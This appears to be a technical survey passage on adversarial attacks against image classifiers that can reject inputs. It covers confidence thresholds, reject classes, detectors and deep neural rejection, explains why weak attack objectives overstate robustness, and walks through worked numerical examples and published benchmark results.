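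Carlini and Wagner chose a logit-based objective over cross-entropy after comparing seven objectives. The gradient of the cross-entropy averaged about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single weight c suited the whole search. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. They also built an L0 version, which repeatedly runs the L2 attack and freezes the pixel that contributes least, and an L∞ version, which penalises every change above a limit and keeps lowering the limit.

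The main experiments used κ = 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that another slight change to such examples may undo the misclassification. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise says that examples made with the default setting lie close to the decision boundary and that those made with higher confidence lie farther away.

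Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) combines DeepFool's linear steps with a bias towards the original image. At each iteration, it projects both the current point and the original onto the approximate boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, usually with a small overshoot. If the new point is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. A short search along the line to the original then brings the best example found even closer to the boundary. FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result.

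### A linear example with a rejection threshold

In an example linear classifier with two classes, z is the logit of the true class minus that of the wrong one, so the true class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The clean image has z = 3, a confidence of 0.953. The weight vector has an L2 norm of 10, so moving the image one unit of L2 distance in the most damaging direction lowers z by 10. The classifier rejects any image whose top probability is below 0.9. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197, so images with z between −2.197 and 2.197 are rejected.

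Dividing the required drop in z by 10 gives the distances:

- rejection begins at (3 − 2.197)/10 ≈ 0.080
- the ordinary boundary is at 3/10 = 0.300
- accepted errors begin at (3 + 2.197)/10 ≈ 0.520

The decision boundary is exactly midway between the points where rejection and accepted error begin, because the rejection region extends the same number of logit units on either side of it. This is true for any starting logit above the threshold and any weight norm. The toy classifier has the same spacing at its threshold of 0.6, with rejection beginning at 3 grey levels, misclassification at 8 and accepted error at 13.

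The search method and its stopping rule determine where an attack ends:

| Attack | L2 change | Confidence in the wrong class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, with its 2% overshoot | 0.306 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.300 | 0.50 | Rejected |
| PGD with steps of 0.08, stopping at the first error | 0.320 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 2.197 | 0.520 | 0.90 | Accepted error |
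| PGD using a whole budget of 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.95 | Accepted error |

DeepFool would need an overshoot of about 73% to reach an accepted error. The Carlini-Wagner attack here minimizes d² + c · max(3 − 10d, −κ), where d is the distance. With κ = 0, it stops at d = 0.300 for every c of at least 0.06, so increasing c further doesn't help. Raising κ to 2.197 moves the stopping point to 0.520, provided c is at least 0.104. With ten classes, this margin would not guarantee a confidence of 0.9, because the other eight classes can also have some of the probability.

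The table lists PGD twice because many versions stop as soon as the classifier errs. Stopping early saves time when every error counts as a success, but under a rejection rule it leaves the rest of the budget unused. A maximum-confidence attack, such as that of Sotgiu and colleagues, keeps raising the wrong class's score after the misclassification until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 0.5 even this attack fails, because it reaches a confidence of only 0.88 in the wrong class. The rejection rule prevents an error here, since no accepted error exists within the budget, but at 0.6 one does. A tester who ran DeepFool and then applied the threshold would see a rejection at both budgets and could easily conclude that the classifier was robust at both.

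### Deep networks are less tidy

For any network with a continuous softmax output and a confidence threshold above 0.5, a minimum-distance attack that stops close enough to a decision boundary always ends in a rejection. On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than 0.5 and the classifier rejects. The probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so it also rejects images close enough to the boundary. Any continuous path from an accepted, correctly classified image to an accepted error must therefore pass through the rejection region, which means the nearest rejected image is closer to the original than the nearest accepted error is.

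The equal spacing is less dependable because it requires z to fall as fast beyond the boundary as before it. If the slope in the example doubled to 20 after the boundary, accepted errors would begin at 0.410, and if it halved to 5, they would begin at 0.739. Forcing a rejection would still take 0.080 in either case, so measuring how easy it is to force rejections gives little information about how hard it is to cause errors.

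Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9, along straight lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to their adversarial examples. This gives some support to a linear picture. But the examples came from a minimum-distance attack, so the lines mostly cover the region before the decision boundary, and whether an error is accepted depends on what happens past it. Mądry and colleagues observed that as adversarial perturbations grew larger, they aligned less with the gradient at the original image. The best direction for a small change may therefore work poorly for a change large enough to get past the rejection rule.

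Having more than two classes complicates the search further. The nearest boundary may lead to a class whose probability never reaches the threshold, while a more distant boundary leads to a class whose probability does. Maximising the cross-entropy can also favour an image that is rejected over one that is accepted and misclassified. Suppose one altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between two wrong classes, while another gives the true class 0.05 and a single wrong class 0.95. The losses are 6.9 and 3.0, so PGD ranks the first image higher, but a threshold of 0.9 rejects it and accepts the second. This can't happen with only two classes, because any probability the true class loses goes to the one wrong class.

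Rejection regions that a network learns may have different shapes from those derived from softmax confidence. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained networks with an extra output for rejection and found that PGD sometimes missed accepted errors because a single step could jump over the small gap between the correct class's region and the rejection region. They therefore shrank the step size as the search went on. They also point out that ordinary DeepFool can cross the estimated boundary of a wrong class and still land where the network rejects, because the estimate ignores the rejection output.

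### Gradient masking and BPDA

An attack can also fail because the gradient is useless, even though accepted errors exist within the budget. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It divides all logits by a large constant, such as 100, before the softmax during training, and removes the division afterward. The network learns to compensate by producing logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

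With logits this large, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that follow it leave the image unchanged. But the decision boundaries had hardly shifted, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image with perturbations not much larger than before.

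Such scaling would also make a fixed confidence threshold ineffective. If z and its weights in the linear example become 100 times larger, the boundary stays at 0.300, but rejection now begins at 0.298 and accepted errors begin at 0.302. The classifier would make the same predictions as before but reject almost nothing. A minimum-distance attack with a small overshoot would then produce accepted errors, so whether it ends in the rejection region depends on both the threshold and the scale of the logits.

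*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values. Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence is random, but an attacker can average them over many runs. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computation, which an attacker can often avoid with a change of variables.

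For shattered gradients they developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which works out how the output depends on each pixel. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a preprocessing step q changes the image only slightly, so that q(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient is then

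∇ₓ F(q(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ F(u), evaluated at u = q(x),

where F is whatever quantity the attacker wants to raise.

Suppose the toy classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Small changes to the toy image now have no effect, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD stay where they started. If the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity when computing the gradient, they recover the old gradient of the gap between B and A, (12, −10, 8, −5). Moving each pixel 12 levels in the direction of its gradient sign still leaves the rounded values unchanged, but at 13 levels all four pixels round to new values, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The classifier then assigns B a probability of 0.87, above the threshold of 0.6. Without the rounding, the same 13 levels gave 0.62. The rounding blocks the smaller attacks but makes this one stronger, and an attacker using the true gradient would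 never find it.

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well would be simpler, but Athalye and colleagues found this worked far less well against one defence and failed against another, because the attack was fooling a different classifier. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

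A rejection rule can also leave an attacker without a useful gradient. The decision to accept or reject jumps at a threshold and has a derivative of zero on either side, so differentiating it doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The score that the rule compares with the threshold is often smooth, and white-box attackers can follow its gradient instead.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget fail on some images. The last sign also applies to a classifier that rejects, because an attacker with no limit could substitute a genuine image of another class that the classifier accepts. If an attack never finds accepted errors even at enormous budgets, the search is probably at fault.

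### AutoAttack

Testers can get misleading results from PGD without any deliberate obfuscation, for instance by choosing a bad step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove such choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them finds a misclassified version:

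| Component | Search | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Largest loss within the budget | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Best margin for a chosen wrong class within the budget | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Random changes within the budget, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

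APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image found so far.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is a loss that avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form it is

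DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the toy image, with logits 2, 1 and 0, it is −0.5, and it becomes positive once the classifier errs. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with that of the chosen class and slightly changes the denominator.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published defences. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD had estimated that network's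 robustness fairly accurately, but the other results show that relying on one loss is risky.

These figures are for classifiers that always answer, and AutoAttack's standard success check doesn't test whether the classifier would accept the image. FAB is the component most likely to produce images that the classifier rejects. Croce and Hein left it out of their tests of randomised defences because its examples lie on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the classifier can make them fail. A confidence threshold also rejects these examples because they are so close to the boundary.

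A less obvious weakness of DLR is that it doesn't reward the extra confidence that comes from scaling up the logits. Suppose a wrong class has a logit of 2, the true class has 1 and a third class has 0. The wrong class has a confidence of 0.67, and DLR is 0.5. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 0.87, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.8, but DLR is still 0.5. This insensitivity to scale is also what protects the attack from masking. Bryniarski and colleagues say that automated attacks of this kind are generally difficult to apply to defences with a detector. The repair is simpler for a confidence threshold, where the tester has to use an objective that rewards confidence in a wrong class and keep searching after the first misclassification until the classifier accepts the image or the budget runs out.

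## Rejection by low confidence or by an extra output class

Classifiers commonly reject an input either when their confidence falls below a threshold or through an extra output class for rejection. Both methods give the attacker smooth scores to follow, so an ordinary gradient attack mainly needs a different objective to maximise. Published results on these defences have depended heavily on how well the testers chose that objective.

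### Maximising confidence in a wrong class

PGD on the cross-entropy can prefer a rejected image to an accepted error, because this loss depends only on the probability of the true class. With a rejection threshold of 0.8, it ranks the first of these two altered images higher:

| True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3.00 | Rejection |
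| 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.53 | Accepted error |

Cross-entropy loss increases with the total probability of the wrong classes, 1 − p_y, regardless of how that total is divided among them. With K classes, the largest wrong-class probability can be anywhere from (1 − p_y)/(K − 1) to 1 − p_y. With ten classes, an attack could reduce the true class's probability to zero and still leave no wrong class above 1/9, or about 0.11.

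The right objective follows from the definition of an accepted error. Some wrong class k must have the highest probability, and that probability must reach the threshold τ. If τ is above 1/2, a wrong class that reaches it automatically has the highest probability, because no other class can also have more than half. An accepted error therefore exists within the budget exactly when

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of maxₖ≠ᵧ pₖ(x + δ) ≥ τ.

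The quantity to maximise is the largest wrong-class probability. It doesn't contain τ, so keeping the threshold secret doesn't hinder the search. (With τ at 1/2 or below, the attacker must also check that pₖ exceeds p_y.)

This search can raise the probability of whichever wrong class currently leads, but the class that leads early may never reach the threshold. Alternatively, the attacker can run a separate search for each wrong class and keep the best result, which takes nine times as much computation with ten classes. Maximising ln pₖ instead of pₖ leaves the best image unchanged and gives the search a better gradient. The derivative of pₖ with respect to its own logit is pₖ(1 − pₖ), which almost vanishes when pₖ is tiny, while the derivative of ln pₖ is 1 − pₖ.

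### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduced CCAT, a defence that trains a network to be unsure about altered images so that a confidence threshold can reject them. Standard adversarial training instead teaches the network to be confident in the true class for every change up to a set size. Stutz et al. suspected that this confidence generalises poorly to larger or different kinds of changes, since adversarial examples often appear just beyond that size.

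In each training batch, half the images stay clean. For the other half, PGD looks for the altered image with the highest wrong-class probability, and the network learns to output a mixture of the correct answer and a uniform guess:

target = λ · (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

The exponent ρ sets how fast the target probability for the true class falls as the largest pixel change grows, and the experiments use ρ = 10. With ten classes, this probability is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the largest pixel change is a tenth of the budget, and 0.10, equal to random guessing, at the full budget. This steep fall helps explain why CCAT rejects images with tiny changes.

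Lower confidence can also protect clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues prove this for a toy problem with two points that lie ε apart and belong to different classes. Standard adversarial training teaches the classifier to give each point's label to the other point too, so at best it gives both points the label of the more frequent one. CCAT only teaches it to predict all classes equally at distance ε, which doesn't favor the wrong label over the correct one, so it classifies both points correctly. On CIFAR-10, with no images rejected, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of clean images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on the same mix of clean and altered images.

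Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that each network they compared accepts 99% of the held-out clean images that it classifies correctly. For CCAT on SVHN, the threshold is about 0.6.

For L∞ changes, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks. Two were white-box attacks using PGD. The first maximized the cross-entropy, with 200 iterations and 50 random starts. The second maximized the largest wrong-class probability, with 1,000 iterations and 11 starts, one of them at the clean image. It also used backtracking, taking a step only if the objective improved and otherwise shortening the step. The other five attacks were black-box, one of which drew 5,000 random perturbations. For each test image, they kept the most confident error that any attack found.

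Their error measure counts only images for which the classifier accepts at least one version within the budget, and gives the fraction of these images that have an accepted error. It is slightly more lenient than T(ε), because rejecting a clean image doesn't count as an error. The earlier example of 1,000 images, with a T(ε) of 40%, would score between 35% and 40%.

The table shows this error in per cent for CCAT and for adversarial training (AT) on batches in which half the images are clean. Both methods used only the L∞ changes in the top row for training. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

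| Test attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

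The training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, and the larger budgets were 0.4 and 0.06, respectively. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CCAT did no better than adversarial training against the attack used in training, but it did much better on all three datasets against attacks with norms not used in training.

On SVHN, the best single run of any attack against adversarial training reached an error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% for all runs combined. Against CCAT, the best single run reached only 23.6%, while 84 runs combined reached 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues read this as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack. It also suggests that more runs might have raised the error further, since each run was still finding errors that the others had missed.

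### A stronger attack on CCAT

Chen and colleagues attacked CCAT again in 2023, running a separate search for each wrong class k to maximise ln pₖ. Each search used 200 iterations, several starting points and three step sizes. They trained CCAT as Stutz and colleagues had, and compared the new attack with the earlier PGD attack with backtracking. The table shows robust accuracy, here defined as 1 − T(ε), in per cent.

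| Dataset and L∞ budget | PGD with backtracking | One search per wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 |

Under the stronger attack, CCAT had a total robust loss of 0.723 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 0.500 for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold. These losses count a rejection as an error only when the image is clean. On SVHN, the stronger attack changed the ranking by raising CCAT's loss from 0.359 to 0.547, slightly above the 0.539 for adversarial training. CCAT kept a clear lead only on MNIST at the larger budget.

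The new attack takes roughly three times as many gradient steps per image as the other, counting all the classes, starts and step sizes, so the gain may not come entirely from splitting the search by class. Other evidence suggests that the split does help. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* reports tests of CCAT with a different network, using a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images. CCAT's accuracy on accepted images was 51.68% under ordinary PGD and 34.21% under an attack that targets each wrong class separately. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training that keeps the outputs on clean and altered images close together, the figures were 57.62% and 53.69%.

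Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks, so they didn't retest CCAT's best results, which were for L2, L1 and L0 attacks. Given what happened to the L∞ figures, relying on these results seems unwise until someone retests them with the stronger search.

### Rectified confidence

A network can assign a high probability to a wrong class, so a high top probability is imperfect evidence that the answer is right. The probability of the true class, which *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* calls the true confidence, would be much better evidence. If the top probability is above 1/2, the true confidence is above 1/2 when the answer is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong. But computing the true confidence requires the correct label, which the classifier has to predict.

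The paper's remedy is to learn an estimate. A small extra network produces a correction factor v(x) between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is

R(x) = p_max(x) · v(x).

The ideal factor is v*(x) = p_y(x)/p_max(x), which equals 1 when the classifier's prediction is correct. During adversarial training, the extra network learns to make R match the true confidence on altered images.

The theorem concerns two images, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. Pick a number ξ from 0 up to but not including 1. If the top probability of both images exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), and v is within ξ/2 of v* at both, then R is above 1/2 for the correct image and below 1/2 for the wrong one. (A bound on the ratio of v to v* also works.)

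The proof takes two short steps. For the correct image, v* is 1, so v is at least 1 − ξ/2 and

R > (1 − ξ/2)/(2 − ξ) = 1/2.

For the wrong image, p_y is at most 1 − p_max, so

R ≤ p_y + p_max · ξ/2 ≤ 1 − p_max(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

The altered image with probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02 has an ideal factor of 0.08/0.90 ≈ 0.09. With ξ = 0.2, the learned factor is at most 0.19, so R is at most 0.17 and the classifier rejects the image at a threshold of 1/2. But if the attacker can also raise the factor to 0.95, R becomes 0.86 and the classifier accepts the wrong prediction.

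That second case is outside the theorem, which assumes that v is still accurate on the altered image. This is a demanding assumption because v comes from a neural network that the attacker can also try to fool. Nobody can check it at test time either, since v* depends on the true label. The paper acknowledges that only some inputs meet the conditions (about half of the adversarial images in one test) and that the false rejection rate is hard to control when both thresholds apply. Its main experiments therefore use a threshold on R alone, which the theorem doesn't cover.

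The paper includes adaptive attacks with five objectives, each combining a term for fooling the classifier with a term for raising R or otherwise misleading the extra network. Each attack runs for 500 steps from 10 starting points. Rectified confidence still outperformed the other rejection rules in the comparison. Another test used a Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the extra network. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose from 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone to 3.28 for fooling both. However, the attack had to raise R above its median on the training images. A threshold that strict would reject about half of ordinary training images, so the distance is little evidence of how hard the attack would be at a threshold anyone would use.

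In Chen and colleagues' re-evaluation, the attack maximised ln v(x) + ln pₖ(x), the logarithm of the rectified confidence in class k, for each wrong class k. Rectified confidence had a total robust loss of 0.512 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.500 for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The gap is 12 images out of 1,000, and they trained each network only once, so the two are best regarded as tied. Even in the original paper's tests, where PGD targeted only the classifier, rectified confidence raised the accuracy on accepted images by less than one percentage point, from 57.30% to 58.21%.

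### Networks that learn when to reject

A network with an extra reject output rejects an image when that output has the highest logit, so it needs no threshold. An ordinary attack can count this rejection as a success, because it treats every class other than the true one as a success. If the logits are 1 for the true class, 2 for a wrong class and 3 for rejection, the usual margin (the highest other logit minus the true class's logit) is 3 − 1 = 2, which indicates success even though the classifier has rejected the image.

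Laidlaw and Feizi repaired the margin for their method CARL, which trains the classes and the reject output together. With r as the reject output, their attack maximises

maxₖ≠ᵧ,ᵣ zₖ(x′) − max( z_y(x′), zᵣ(x′) ).

This is positive exactly when x′ is an accepted error, and in the example it is 2 − 3 = −1. They tried three variations in PGD. The first subtracts the sum of the two logits instead of the larger logit. The second moves gradually from the usual margin to the new one during the search, and the third switches halfway. Both of these deal with the true class before the reject output, which helps the search escape local maxima. They also adapted DeepFool in two ways. The simpler version aims only at real wrong classes. The other estimates each wrong class's boundaries with the true class and the reject output, and takes the step that crosses both.

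CARL's training loss for altered images is small if either the true class or the reject output has a high probability. One version is −ln(p_y + pᵣ), and a weight λ balances it against the ordinary loss on clean images. A network trained against one attack tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between attacks at random during training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for this loss, in percent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images for which at least one of the six attacks caused an error that the network did not reject.

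| Network | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 |

At λ = 1, the best single attack found accepted errors for 30.1% of images, and all six attacks together found them for 35.8%. CARL has low error rates, but it rejects a great many clean images. At λ = 1, T(ε) would be between 35.8% and 65.8%, depending on how many of the rejected clean images also allow an accepted error. When CARL rejected only 3.7% of clean images, it was more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network but easier to attack.

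Kato and colleagues' method, ATRO, trains a classifier f and a separate rejection function r instead of adding an extra class. It rejects an image when r(x) ≤ 0. For two classes, the training loss applies Chow's penalties, including c for a rejection, to the worst version of each image within the budget. Unlike CARL, ATRO therefore penalises forced rejections during training. The worst-case loss isn't differentiable, so training uses a smoother upper bound that grows when r is high and the label is wrong, or when r is low.

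One test of ATRO was to distinguish CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from everything else, with c = 0.3. Under an L∞ attack of 8/255, its error was 16.7% with 3.8% of images rejected. The same kind of network without adversarial training had an error of 32.7% and rejected 4.1%. Because the networks differed in adversarial training, the result doesn't show what rejection contributed. The task is also easier than it sounds, since always answering "not an aeroplane" would give an error of only 10% if the test set kept its usual proportions. A version of ATRO built on SelectiveNet, which also handles many classes, had an error of 46.8% under attack while rejecting 28.3% of images. The attack in that test targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is weaker than trying them all.

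*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* compares CARL and ATRO on CIFAR-10, using the same network design and rejecting at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under the attack that targets each wrong class separately, accuracy on accepted images was 46.17% for CARL and 32.53% for ATRO, compared with 53.69% for TRADES with a plain confidence threshold. These attacks were not designed around the rejection rule, so an adaptive attack could lower all three figures.

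Chen and colleagues tested another network with an extra reject class, which they trained against PGD. Its total robust loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.533, again slightly worse than the 0.500 for a plain threshold. The loss was the same for every rejection cost they tried, which means their attacks found almost no additional images they could force it to reject. On MNIST and SVHN, it rejected no clean test images. The network seems to have learned to almost never use its reject output.

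### Evidential adversarial training

In a more recent paper, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) train a network to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of the α's. With three classes and evidence of 8, 0 and 0, the parameters are 9, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. With no evidence for any class, each probability is 1/3.

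The classifier rejects an image when the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is above a threshold. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It doesn't depend directly on the total amount of evidence, so parameters of 9, 1 and 1 give the same entropy as 90, 10 and 10. The rule is therefore similar to a confidence threshold, and the same attack applies. With ten classes, raising a wrong class to 0.9 lowers the entropy to at most 0.54, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess.

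The training loss has two parts. The first fits the labels of clean images and discourages evidence for wrong classes. The second penalises the difference between ln α on the clean image and ln α on an altered version. PGD chooses the altered version to maximise this difference, so the training attack targets the evidence as well as the predicted class.

Sournac and colleagues compared the method with six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used two network designs, four ways of augmenting the training images and three random seeds. Their main measure of rejection, AUGRC, averages the share of all images that the classifier accepts and misclassifies over the full range of thresholds, so lower is better. These are CIFAR-10 results for the larger network, averaged over clean images and images attacked by AutoAttack with an L∞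 budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy without rejection (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84 | 6.52 |

IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP are two of the stronger existing methods. IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training but had a worse AUGRC, so a network can make fewer errors while getting worse at flagging them. The evidential method led on both measures. Its advantage under attack came more from ranking errors well than from making fewer of them. With basic augmentation, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.38%, slightly below IKL-AT's 56.18%, but its AUGRC was better, at 10.70 against 11.27.

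The special training attack doesn't seem to be responsible. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, AUGRC improved from 6.67 to 6.38 in the setting they tested, and accuracy fell only from 71.51% to 71.26%. But removing the penalty on changes in ln α cut accuracy to 20.11%.

The attacks in the benchmark's test protocol, PGD with 20 or 100 steps and AutoAttack, search for misclassifications but don't target the uncertainty score by lowering the entropy of wrong answers. Standard AutoAttack also returns the original image whenever it fails to find an error. The images that the classifier still gets right are then clean ones, usually with high confidence, which makes the errors easier to pick out. This effect can be large. With rectified confidence, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 84.32% under AutoAttack but only 58.21% under PGD with 100 steps,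 although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. The evidential method's lead in AUGRC could therefore shrink, as CCAT's lead on SVHN did, under an attack that searches separately for each wrong class and keeps raising that class's probability until the budget runs out.

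## Rejection by a detector or by unusual internal features

A confidence threshold uses only the classifier's final probabilities, so an attacker who can raise the probability of a wrong class far enough can get past it. Other defences use more evidence. Some add a detector, often a second neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Others use the classifier's internal features, which are the numbers its layers compute on the way from the pixels to the logits. These defences reject an image if its features are too far from those of the training images.

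With a detector g, the attacker must find a single perturbation that makes the classifier get the image wrong and keeps g's output below the rejection threshold. A distance rule usually replaces the last part of the classifier, so one set of scores determines both the class and whether to reject. Many distance rules need no adversarial examples for training, which saves a lot of computation.

### Neural rejection on the iCub robot

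*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) studies the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network each time someone shows it a new object, so it uses a fixed ImageNet network to turn each 128 × 128 colour image into 4,096 features. A much smaller classifier, which the robot can update quickly, then turns the features into a class.

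The original small classifier was linear, and a linear score can keep growing as the features move away from all the training data. Melis and colleagues replaced it with support vector machines that use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The score for class k is then

s_k(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b,

where z is the image's feature vector, the zᵢ are training examples that serve as reference points, and γ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. The weight wᵢ is positive for examples of class k and negative for the others. Far from every reference point, all the exponentials vanish and only b remains. With a single reference point, w = 1, γ = 1 and b = −0.5, the score is 0.5 at the point itself, −0.13 at a distance of 1 and −0.48 at a distance of 2.

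The neural rejection rule returns the highest-scoring class if its score is above zero and rejects the image otherwise. Raising this threshold rejects more adversarial images but also more clean ones.

Melis and colleagues expected this rule to work against what they call blind-spot examples, images whose features lie in a region that has few training images but that the classifier still assigns to some class. But if an attacker can move an image's features close to the training images of another class, no rule based on those features can reject the image without also rejecting genuine members of that class. Only changing the features themselves would help, which for the iCub means retraining the deep network. Biggio and Roli's account of the test showed that large perturbations did move the features close to another class's training images. Even so, with the rule in place, the attacker needed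 a considerably larger perturbation for the same chance of an error.

### Deep neural rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues extended the rule to several layers, reasoning that an image whose features look normal in the last layer may still look odd in earlier ones. Their method, deep neural rejection, works as follows:

1. Take the features of the image at three layers of a trained network.
2. Give each layer's features to its own RBF support vector machine, which produces a score for every class.
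3. Join the three sets of scores (30 numbers for ten classes) and give them to a fourth RBF support vector machine, the combiner, which produces the final scores s₁ to s₁₀.
4. Return the class with the highest final score if it is above the threshold θ, and reject the image otherwise.

The last step is the same as adding a reject class with a constant score s₀ = θ and choosing the highest of the eleven scores. To avoid overfitting, the combiner trains on scores for images outside the layer machines' training set.

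Sotgiu and colleagues attacked the system with projected gradient descent on

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), with j running over the wrong classes only,

which the attacker tries to make as low as possible within an L2 budget. Leaving out the reject class matters. If s₀ were one of the competitors, the attack could count a rejection as a success. And whenever s₀ was the highest competitor, the search would have no reason to raise any wrong class, since a constant has no gradient.

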